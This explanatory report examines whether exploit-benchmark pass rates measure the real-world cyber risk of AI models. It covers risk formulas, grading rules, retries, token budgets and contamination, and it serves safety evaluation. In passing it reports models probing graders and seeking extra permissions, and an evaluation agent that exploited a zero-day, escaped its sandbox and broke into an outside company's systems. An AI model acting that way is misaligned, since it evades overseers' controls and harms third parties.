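# Does exploit success measure the real-world cyber risk of an AI model?

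## What is exploit success, and what would it have to predict?

Exploit success is the pass/fail result of a test in which researchers ask an AI model to attack flawed software and then check, usually with a program, whether the attack worked. AI developers, universities and government institutes use such tests to judge how dangerous a model could be if a hacker used it. The best models have become good at these tests. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several of Anthropic's models 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only to selected organizations, built eight working attacks from them, and the next-best model built two.

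Whether the first model is four times as dangerous as the second depends on much that a laboratory test leaves out, including victims, criminals and money.

### A flaw, an exploit and a test

Suppose a small clinic takes bookings through a website that runs on commercial software. The software's programmers forgot a check, so anyone who sends a certain unusual request can open a page meant for staff. The missing check is a vulnerability, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat could exploit or trigger. The unusual request is an exploit, meaning code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. Opening a staff page is a modest effect. The strongest is usually arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they choose on the clinic's server.

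The flaw is a zero-day as long as the package's vendor doesn't know about it. It becomes an n-day once the vendor discloses it, usually along with a patch, and it normally gets a number in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The clinic stays exposed until it installs the patch. Xiao and colleagues consider n-days more dangerous in some ways, because an attacker can compare the old software with the new and see what the vendor changed. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

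Security researchers call a request that only crashes the booking site a proof of concept, which is less than an exploit. It shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't show that an attacker could use the flaw to do harm. The difference matters when reading scores. In the Firefox tests, Mythos Preview produced crashes from 14 of the 18 patches and full exploits from eight.

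Researchers can turn the clinic into a test in several ways. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, they would build a copy or a toy version of the site and hide a secret string, the flag, behind the staff page. Submitting the flag solves the task. CTFs began as practice for people. In *CVE-Bench*, a talk introducing a benchmark of 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications, Kang describes CTFs as training exercises and doubts that they represent real software. A cyber range would simulate the clinic's whole network, and the model would have to get from the website to the patient database.

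### Two meanings of "binary"

The word "binary" has two meanings in this field. A binary score is either pass or fail. A binary is also a compiled program, the machine code that a computer runs, and "binary exploitation" means attacking such programs, often by corrupting their memory. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses both senses. It opens with "Exploitation is not a binary event", a criticism of pass/fail scoring, and then tests models on V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, which it calls a known hard target for binary exploitation. From here on, "binary" means pass/fail. Many pass/fail tests involve compiled programs, but Kang's uses web applications.

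Lee and Brumley object that a single pass/fail result hides how far a model got. Their benchmark splits an exploit into 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed lines of code to arbitrary code execution. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) similarly awards partial credit in CTFs for checkpoints such as recovering a password. These scores are more detailed, but each component is still pass/fail, and together they measure technical progress against a test target. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI systems that attack software and found that binary metrics still dominate the benchmarks.

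### Where exploitation sits in an attack

If the attacker wants the clinic's money, a working exploit gets them part of the way. The defense company Lockheed Martin divides an attack into seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses those stages to organize Google DeepMind's tests.

| Stage | At the clinic |
|---|---|
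| Reconnaissance | The attacker looks for organizations that run the flawed package and picks the clinic |
| Weaponization | The attacker packages an exploit with the malicious program it will carry |
| Delivery | The package reaches the clinic's server |
| Exploitation | The flaw gives way and the attacker's code runs |
| Installation | The malicious program settles in, so that the attacker can come back |
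| Command and control | The program takes orders from the attacker's computer |
| Actions on objectives | The attacker copies the patient records, or locks them and demands a ransom |

Even the last row stops short of payment, because the attacker still has to negotiate a ransom and collect it. An exploit test covers the exploitation row and some of the preparation before it. (Lockheed Martin's "weaponization" is a little broader than the usual sense of the word, which is turning a demonstration exploit into something reliable enough for real attacks.)

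The non-profit MITRE keeps a more detailed map called ATT&CK. It lists 15 goals an attacker may pursue, among them initial access, higher-level permissions, stealth and theft of data. Exploitation isn't one of them. An exploit can help an attacker reach several of these goals, but there are other ways to reach each one. Someone with a receptionist's stolen password can log in to the clinic without exploiting anything. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a think-tank analysis by Jiwon Lim, reports that 82 percent of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and notes that many operations succeed with stolen or leaked credentials. The figure suggests that attackers don't rely only on software flaws, but it doesn't show how many could do without an exploit, because an intrusion without malware can still begin with one.

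Rodriguez and colleagues studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and concluded that existing tests concentrate on exploitation and neglect reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping a foothold once inside). But there is a decent argument for focusing on exploitation. Xiao and colleagues grant that a real campaign also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, but say exploit development has historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise. If one stage holds most attackers back and they can manage the rest, a test of that stage is especially useful, even though it is only one row in the table.

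### Risk as a product

NIST's definition of *risk* combines two things: how bad an event would be and how likely it is. For cyberattacks, which happen many times a year, researchers usually write this as a product:

**risk = attempts × chance of success × loss per success**

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, further divide attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. What a model contributes is the difference it makes to the product. In the notation of Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, with N for attempts, P for the chance of success and h for the loss, that is

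**contribution = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)**

If every stage of an attack has to succeed, the attack's chance of success, P, is the product of the stages' chances of success, each given that all earlier stages succeeded.

A model's contribution to yearly losses can vary widely even when its exploit score stays the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals attack clinics like this one 1,000 times a year, and each success costs $50,000. Exploitation works 20 percent of the time, and all the other stages together work 10 percent of the time, so P is 2 percent and the yearly loss is $1 million. If a model raises exploitation to 80 percent, P rises to 8 percent and the loss to $4 million, so the model's contribution is $3 million. But if criminals could already buy an exploit that works 80 percent of the time, the loss was $4 million before the model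 was released, and its contribution is zero. If the model instead makes attacks so easy that newcomers double the number of attempts, the loss rises from the original $1 million to $8 million, and the contribution is $7 million.

Improving exploit success raises the chance of a break-in by less when attackers have other ways into a network. Anterola and colleagues treat phishing (tricking staff with a fake message) and exploitation as alternative routes, so the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by exploit). If the chance by phishing is 50 percent, an eightfold increase in the chance by exploit, from 10 to 80 percent, raises the chance of getting in from 55 to 90 percent.

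So an exploit score is evidence about one probability inside P. It can also be evidence about N if the testers record costs. Xiao and colleagues found that Mythos Preview's exploits for the Windows kernel cost about $2,000 each in model fees, and they expect such prices to bring in many more capable attackers. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the best tools available without it, and a score for the model alone doesn't include that comparison.

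### Why testers like the measure, and what it leaves open

A program can check whether an exploit works, whereas the number of attempts, the losses and the plans of criminals are hard to observe, especially before a model's release. In the Firefox tests, this check required no human judgment. An exploit passed only if it read a random secret from a file it should not have been able to reach, and did so on the vulnerable version of the software but not on the patched one. The check is also easy to repeat. For the earlier step of producing a crash, Xiao and colleagues ran three of the models 50 times on each vulnerability, which measures how reliably a model succeeds as well as whether it can succeed at all. Lee and Brumley have published their code and test environments, so outsiders can rerun the benchmark on new models.

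A binary result also appeals to people who want to set rules. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers strengthen safeguards once a model completes a simulated attack on a 32-step corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero. They prefer this to a cutoff such as 5 percent because a line between never and sometimes is "harder to dispute."

Exploit success is therefore an objective measurement, in that different people who follow the same procedure should get about the same answer. But a measurement can easily be objective without being a valid proxy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it's supposed to measure. The paper reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from many fields and found that 81.3 percent scored at least some answers by exact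 match, a highly objective method, but only 53.4 percent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that a capability, unlike height, can't be measured directly. Testers infer it from performance on tasks, and that inference can be wrong because of a flaw in the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cybersecurity test with a budget so tight that it halts the model mid-attack, which makes the model look less capable than it is. The inference can also be wrong because an ability shown in the test doesn't carry over to the setting where people would use it. Judging risk requires a further inference from capability, and Murray and colleagues call capability assessments an "imperfect proxy" for risk. The Firefox result is excellent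 evidence that Mythos Preview could exploit certain Firefox flaws under test conditions, fairly good evidence that it is skilled at exploitation in general, and much thinner evidence about how much harm its release would cause.

How accurate a proxy must be depends on its use. A developer deciding which of two models needs tighter safeguards only needs scores that rank them correctly by risk. An official estimating next year's losses also needs to know how much the risks differ. Either way, treating exploit success as a measure of real-world risk means accepting four premises.

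1. The check records a real exploit. A model might obtain the flag through a shortcut or an error in the task. Kang calls automatic checking one of the most pressing problems for benchmarks of this type, and says that in some tests of AI agents more than half the tasks contain errors.

2. Success carries over to real targets. Xiao and colleagues tested the Firefox exploits against a standalone build of the browser's JavaScript engine, since that made checking simple, and a real victim runs the full browser. He and colleagues conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what a system can do in practice. Errors in the other direction are possible too: according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tests can understate risk when they fail to draw out a model's full ability, or when the model gets stuck on something a human helper would easily fix.

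3. Attackers lack this ability and would use it if they had it. The scarcity of exploit developers speaks for the premise. Against it, CSIS finds that most attackers who use AI still rely on established methods, which the technology makes faster and cheaper. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue for this reason that an assessment has to study whether criminals adopt a tool, and not just what the tool can do.

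4. More exploitation means more harm. An attacker who swaps a phishing email for an exploit, and then steals the same records, has added an exploit to the world and no new loss. Defenders also get a say, since a clinic that keeps its booking site on a separate network from its patient records may lose the site and nothing else. But the premise can also fail in the opposite direction, if exploits open up richer or better-defended victims whom phishing didn't reach. Murray and colleagues call that target uplift, and it raises the loss per success, a term that no pass/fail result contains.

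## How do benchmarks decide that an exploit worked?

The first of the four premises is that the check records a real exploit. It is the easiest to examine because most testers publish their rules. These rules vary widely. A model can pass one benchmark by crashing a program, but to pass another it must run its own code inside a browser engine with the usual defenses on. This section covers six benchmarks, ordered roughly by how strongly a pass indicates that a model can attack real systems.

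### Flags, crashes and web attacks

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four professional-level competitions, and a model passes a task by submitting the right flag. Flags are too hard to guess by luck, so a correct one is good evidence that the model got past whatever protected it. In Cybench, though, the protection is only a contest puzzle. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, finds that Mythos Preview scores about as high as Cybench allows.

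The same check is much stronger when real software protects the flag. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 such flags. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, captured ten flags, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol captured one.

CyberGym also uses real software but requires only a proof of concept, not a working exploit. It covers 1,507 old vulnerabilities. For each, the model gets a description and the program's source code, and has to write an input that crashes the program. It passes if the input crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one, which ties the crash to the right flaw. Lee and Brumley call crash detection a low bar in vulnerability research, and point out that a fuzzer, a program that feeds software semi-random input, can also trigger a bug. Models have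 improved quickly on CyberGym. The best score was about 20 percent when it came out. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of an OpenAI model for security work, has since reached 85.6 percent, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*.

CVE-Bench, which Kang introduced, is a set of 40 web applications that a model must actually attack. The model passes by achieving any one of eight outcomes, such as reading files or gaining higher permissions. Each would be a security breach on a live site, but the score counts them equally even though they may differ in severity. The difficulty also depends on how the benchmark is run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments and withholds both the description of the flaw and the source code, so the model has to find the flaw before it can exploit it. Even so, OpenAI retired CVE-Bench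 in September 2026, along with its internal CTF tasks, because its models had saturated both.

### Code execution through a given flaw

*ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, sets a harder task on a larger scale. The benchmark has 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run arbitrary code on a separate target. The target holds a random flag that can be read only by code running with privileges the attacker shouldn't have. The testers also removed shortcuts, such as built-in commands in V8's test program that would have let a model read files without exploiting anything.

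To succeed, a model must capture the flag using the flaw it was supposed to use. An AI judge reads the record of the run to check whether the model instead got in through an easier bug or a published exploit. In the paper's May 2026 results, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and the older GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15.

The judge rejected 69 of the 226 flags that Mythos Preview had captured and 90 of the 210 that GPT-5.5 had captured. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that the models had usually switched to a more useful flaw they came across near the given one. More rarely, a model abandoned the given flaw as unworkable and searched for new ones elsewhere in the program.

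Those flags clearly shouldn't count when the question is how severe one particular flaw is, which defenders often ask. The answer is less obvious when estimating risk, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw gets them in. However, benchmarks contain old software with other publicly known flaws, and a victim who keeps up with patches won't have those flaws.

OpenAI reports two cases in which GPT-6 Astra exploited flaws other than the one it was given. In a task from ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's benchmark, the model failed to exploit the given flaw but achieved code execution through a different published vulnerability that it recalled. In a newer test, it discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. A rule that accepts only the given flaw rejects both successes. The first is little evidence of how well the model could attack up-to-date software, but the second is more alarming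 than the success the test was designed to detect.

### Defenses on or off

ExploitGym's main results come from runs with standard defenses off. One of these defenses randomizes where a program keeps its code and data in memory, so an attacker can't rely on fixed addresses. Another confines a corrupted V8 to a sandbox, an isolated region of memory. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with such defenses on, most of the exploits failed.

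| What counts as success on ExploitGym | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag through any flaw, defenses off | 226 | 210 |
| Capturing it through the given flaw, defenses off | 157 | 120 |
| Succeeding again with defenses on | 45 | 21 |

Mythos Preview leads by 8 percent in the top row and 31 percent in the middle row, and its count is more than double in the bottom row. All three rows are pass/fail counts on the same benchmark, so a reader who saw only one could conclude that the models are nearly equal or that one is twice as good. The paper's headline result is the middle row. The bottom row is probably the most relevant to risk, because most real targets run these defenses, but it rests on small numbers and a single rerun.

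Changing this setting cut GPT-5.4's total from 54 to 3. In one of the cases it lost, the model had started from a V8 bug that crashed only a special debugging version of the engine, and turned it into full code execution in 71 minutes for about $16. That is impressive work, but the exploit depended on the missing defenses.

Testers can also leave a defense off without noticing. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used browser, with experts supervising but giving no hints. The model produced a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit so that it worked on the public release.

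### Sixteen rungs

ExploitBench keeps V8's defenses on and doesn't use an AI judge. It gives the model one of 41 known V8 bugs, along with the patch that fixed it, and checks separately for 16 capabilities. To pass the memory-reading test, for example, an exploit has to retrieve a random number that the grading program has hidden. The program runs each test three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the exploit works all three times. For arbitrary code execution, the exploit has to set a value that ordinary JavaScript can't change.

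In May 2026, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs. Lee and Brumley also tested eight publicly available models. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, reached code execution, on a single bug, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool instead of the benchmark's standard setup. The other seven all score zero on a pass/fail measure.

Two of those seven are Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting the bugs on which each model reached each level gives a very different picture from the tie:

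| Level reached (number of bugs out of 41) | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug, for example with a crash | 5 | 23 | 37 |
| Gains some control of memory inside the sandbox | 0 | 16 | 35 |
| Reaches memory outside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Redirects the program | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Runs its own code | 0 | 0 | 18 |

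Haiku rarely gets further than running the flawed code, a step that takes little more than reading the patch. Gemini triggers more than half the bugs and turns 16 of them into tools an exploit developer would recognize, but it never gets past the sandbox.

How much this difference matters depends on who is using the model. An amateur who wants to break into someone's browser gets nothing usable from either model, but Wang and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers could finish partial exploits like Gemini's. The intermediate levels are also useful for forecasting, because they can give some warning before a model achieves code execution. A developer who tracked only code execution would see zero for one model after another and then, perhaps, a sudden jump.

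Partial credit can mislead when it is averaged into a single number, as Epoch AI does when it charts ExploitBench results. Nine of the 16 capabilities lie inside the sandbox or below it. A model that achieved all nine on every bug but never ran its own code would average 56 percent. So would a model that completely took over V8 with 23 of the bugs and achieved none of the capabilities on the other 18, though the second model is far more dangerous. Even running the flawed code earns two capabilities, or 12.5 percent, though Lee and Brumley regard that level as a floor and not a result. The counts for each level are much more informative than the average.

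### Simulated theft

Anthropic's SCONE-bench measures success by how many simulated dollars a model takes from smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hold and transfer funds. The benchmark contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model gets a contract's code and has to find and exploit the flaw. Epoch AI instead counts the share of contracts exploited within eight attempts. It gives Mythos Preview a score of 100 percent, based on a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested.

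A dollar figure comes closer to the loss term in the risk equation than anything the other five benchmarks report, because exploiting a smart contract and stealing from it are often the same act, whereas at the clinic they are separate stages. But the testers chose contracts that thieves had already robbed, so the success rate doesn't show how many contracts in general are open to theft. Some of those thefts are also years old, so a model's training data may include accounts of them.

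### Tasks that may be impossible

A failure is harder to interpret than a success because the task may have no solution. Many bugs can crash a program without letting an attacker run code, and Wang and colleagues didn't have a working exploit for every task, so they don't know which of their 898 tasks are solvable. In private correspondence with Epoch AI, they estimated that 60–70 percent of the flaws permit code execution with defenses off. Epoch AI uses the middle of that range, which gives about 584 solvable tasks. By that estimate, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27 percent of the solvable tasks, compared with 17 percent of all tasks, and GPT-5.5's success rate rises from 13 to 21 percent.

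Correcting for the ceiling makes the models seem closer to mastering the test, but it doesn't change their ranking or the ratios between their scores. Some failures also may not show a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often quit early on ExploitGym after deciding that a flaw wasn't exploitable. That judgment would be right on perhaps a third of the tasks, but it scores zero, the same as giving up on an easy task. Refusals also score zero, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks for safety reasons.

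CyberGym scores have a ceiling too. Epoch AI found that about 5 percent of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which implies a limit of 95 percent. It suspects the true limit is lower, because the instructions don't make it clear that only the given flaw counts. When any crash counts, frontier models succeed more than 95 percent of the time. So GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over the standard GPT-5.5, which scored 81.8 percent, may be due more to how the models interpret the instructions than to their skill.

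A benchmark can be harder in one respect and still produce much higher scores. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym because it leaves more defenses on. Yet Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 44 percent of ExploitBench's bugs and succeeded on 17 percent of ExploitGym's tasks. A higher ceiling helps explain the difference, because Lee and Brumley picked bugs for ExploitBench that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable. They also gave the models the patch and three attempts at each bug.

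### Scores since May 2026

In September 2026, about four months after ExploitBench was released, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that the score was inflated because Astra had seen old vulnerabilities in training, as in the case where it recalled a different bug. The company therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

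Memory may explain only part of the drop from 100 to 39 percent. The new bugs may be harder, and some may not be exploitable at all, since nobody has had years to find out. The 39 percent figure is still more informative for judging risk, because it comes from recent flaws in a heavily defended engine, and many users would still have been exposed to them shortly before the test.

Scores on ExploitGym have also risen. noze gives Astra 42.4 percent, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports 48.5 percent for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work that OpenAI released to selected customers in November. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1 percent. If 60–70 percent of the tasks are solvable, GPT-6 Cyber already solves between 69 and 81 percent of those, and the benchmark could be close to its ceiling even though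 the top score is only about 50 percent.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones from May. OpenAI's September tests used a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks and a limit on the model's output instead of a two-hour time limit. The setup can affect the score as much as the model does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4 percent in Wang and colleagues' paper and 25.95 percent in a run by OpenAI. Part of the rise since May therefore comes from the change in the test, though the gain from 32.1 to 48.5 percent is large.

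### Does a pass record a real exploit?

A pass on CyberGym doesn't show that an exploit worked, because the benchmark accepts a crash, which isn't an exploit. On ExploitGym and ExploitBench, a pass almost always means that the model ran code it shouldn't have been able to run on the test target. Models also submitted work that would have passed a weaker check. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, which would have worked once and failed when the memory layout changed. They also found 19 cases of models snooping on the grading program or trying to gain extra permissions. None of these attempts earned credit.

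An AI judge is less reliable than checking for a random number, but ExploitGym's seems to be good enough. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 runs. The one built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted exploits of unrelated bugs in the other two. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's runs. If it made mistakes at the same rate there, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong, which is a tiny difference compared with the effect of switching the defenses on. Judges on other benchmarks may be worse. OpenAI found that the public grader of SEC-bench Pro wasn't accurate enough at tracing a crash to its cause, and added an AI agent to do it.

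So the first premise mostly holds for the stronger checks, as long as "a real exploit" means one that works on the software in the test, with whatever defenses the testers left on. But a model can also carry out a real exploit without passing. In July 2026, OpenAI was running models on ExploitGym with the models' safeguards off and internet access limited. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts that an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited a zero-day in the software that controlled its downloads, escaped the test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Under ExploitGym's rules, a flag obtained that way would count as a failure.

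## How much does the score depend on attempts, budget and setup?

A model's pass rate depends partly on how many tries it gets, the budget for each try, and the software testers use to run it. Changing any of these can change the score as much as switching to a newer model.

### Repeated attempts

In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a leading model solved one hacking challenge in 1.7 percent of its runs. (Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI developers.) That looks like a failing grade, but an attacker often needs only one success and can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

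**1 − (1 − p)^k**

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that every try fails. With p at 1.7 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 19 percent in 12 tries and 82 percent in 100.

Retrying helps less than the formula predicts when the tries fail for a shared reason. A model with a wrong idea, for example, probably tends to stick with it. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tested whether eleven models, all now outdated, could trigger 14 bugs planted in a web server. After each failure, the model saw what had happened, criticized its own attempt and tried again. The paper limited each sequence to five tries because more hadn't helped in early testing, and then let the model start afresh, up to three times in all.

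The attacker also has to recognize which attempt succeeded. This is usually easy for exploits, because the attacker can test each one on their own copy of the software, where no victim will notice the failures. It is much harder when the output is a list of 100 suspected flaws and only one is real, because someone has to check them all.

### Single try or best of 12

Testers allow different numbers of tries before counting a task as failed, and this can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, while model B has a 20 percent chance of solving any task on each independent try. With one try per task, A scores 50 percent and B averages 20 percent. With ten tries, A still scores 50 percent, but B averages about 89 percent.

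| Tasks solved | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In a single try | 50% | 20% |
| At least once in 12 tries | 50% | 93% |
| At least once in 16 tries | 50% | 97% |

Model A is the better assistant for someone who needs a result now, but a patient attacker could do more harm with Model B.

Developers count attempts in different ways, sometimes in the same safety report. According to a roundup of benchmark results by Doroshenko, GPT-5.5 scored 96.3 percent on OpenAI's professional CTF tasks and 93.1 percent on CVE-Bench. A CTF task counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, while the CVE-Bench score is the success rate for a single attempt. If attempts at each task are independent, the CTF score could correspond to a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 24 to 96.3 percent.

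The choice between reporting average success rate and counting scenarios solved at least once also changes how far apart two models seem. Irregular's CyScenarioBench contains ten simulated multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 percent for Astra and 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's rate is more than double Sol's. But OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and Sol solved six, so Astra's count is only 1.5 times Sol's.

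### The cost of a success

Irregular proposes another measure, expected cost per success. It is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs, and it estimates what an attacker would spend on average to succeed once. Irregular works it out for two challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
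| Moving through a network and exploiting an n-day | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The network challenge has more than twice the success rate of the other challenge but costs four times as much per success, partly because its runs could last 1,000 steps instead of 100. Many criminals could afford either amount, and Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved.

The cost to any one attacker depends on luck. The repeated-attempts formula implies that spending about $156 gives a 50 percent chance of solving the cryptography challenge, while a 95 percent chance requires about $670.

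The cost also depends on when the attacker gives up on a run. Successful runs at the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, because they end when the model reaches its goal, while failed runs can use up their whole allowance. If every success cost about $7.15, an attacker who stopped all runs at that point would pay around $172 per success instead of $965. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, worked with Irregular to look for the cutoff with the lowest cost per success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that cost per success is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as they get longer, and rises again once the extra spending goes mostly to runs that will fail. A cost measured at any cutoff other than the lowest-cost one overstates what a sensible attacker would pay.

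Models with the same pass rate can still differ in cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two frontier models also differed in cost on AISI's hardest cyber range. Both passed every completed run, but the median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

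A task that no run has solved has no cost per success, and Irregular treats it as a likely limit of the model's ability. The harder the testers tried, the more likely that is. After 100 failures in a row, the success rate could still plausibly be 3 percent. At $3.81 a run, the expected cost of a success would then be about $130, less than for the challenge the model did solve. Irregular asks testers to state how much they spent before stopping, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit than one abandoned after $2.

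### Token budgets and tooling

Testers usually give each run a budget of steps or tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). The budget mattered little when models soon got stuck anyway. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

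Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5 percent with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about five points for each of the four to five doublings. Each further gain costs more than the last, but the sums are small. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attacker can easily spend more than a test that stops at 2 million tokens.

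OpenAI now reports some results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score, as in its safety report on GPT-5.6. Readers can then see whether performance had leveled off or was still rising when the testers stopped.

The tools a model is given also affect its score. Testers connect the model to an agent scaffold, or harness, which is software that lets it run commands, shows it the results and keeps track of its work. In AISI's long runs, the scaffold also compressed the record of earlier steps so that the model could use more of it. Lee and Brumley found that GPT-5.5 reached code execution on ExploitBench only when the scaffold was OpenAI's own coding tool. In the browser test that took GPT-6 Astra 29 hours, OpenAI let the model direct up to 64 helper agents.

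OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound because better tools or longer runs could reveal more ability. This holds for well-resourced attackers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that organized criminals and state-aligned groups already have scaffolds, and that a scaffold becomes widely available once it is published. But a beginner who can't reproduce the testers' setup may do worse than the score suggests, and Irregular points out that such a beginner may also pay more for each success.

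### Time horizons

A pass rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, so pass rates are difficult to compare across benchmarks or over several years. Time horizons are meant to solve this by measuring a task's difficulty as the time an expert would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 percent. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

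In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of threefold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend. It is unclear by how much, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and none over 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time within the token limit, and the sixth every time without the limit.

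AISI keeps the limit low because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but it understates what each can do.

A separate study by the research firm Lyptus shows how much a larger token budget can raise the score. It found that models' time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, reaching about three hours at 50 percent reliability for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Those runs had a budget of 2 million tokens. When Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to agentlab-fun.pages.dev's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At the doubling time Lyptus found, a gain that large would take about ten months of model progress. Some of it may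 have come from luck, though, because rerunning only the failures also gave the model another try at them.

### Contamination and small task sets

Security researchers publish write-ups of interesting vulnerabilities, often with working exploits, and these may be in a model's training data. This contamination lets a model pass a test by reproducing memorized material, as OpenAI suspects GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench.

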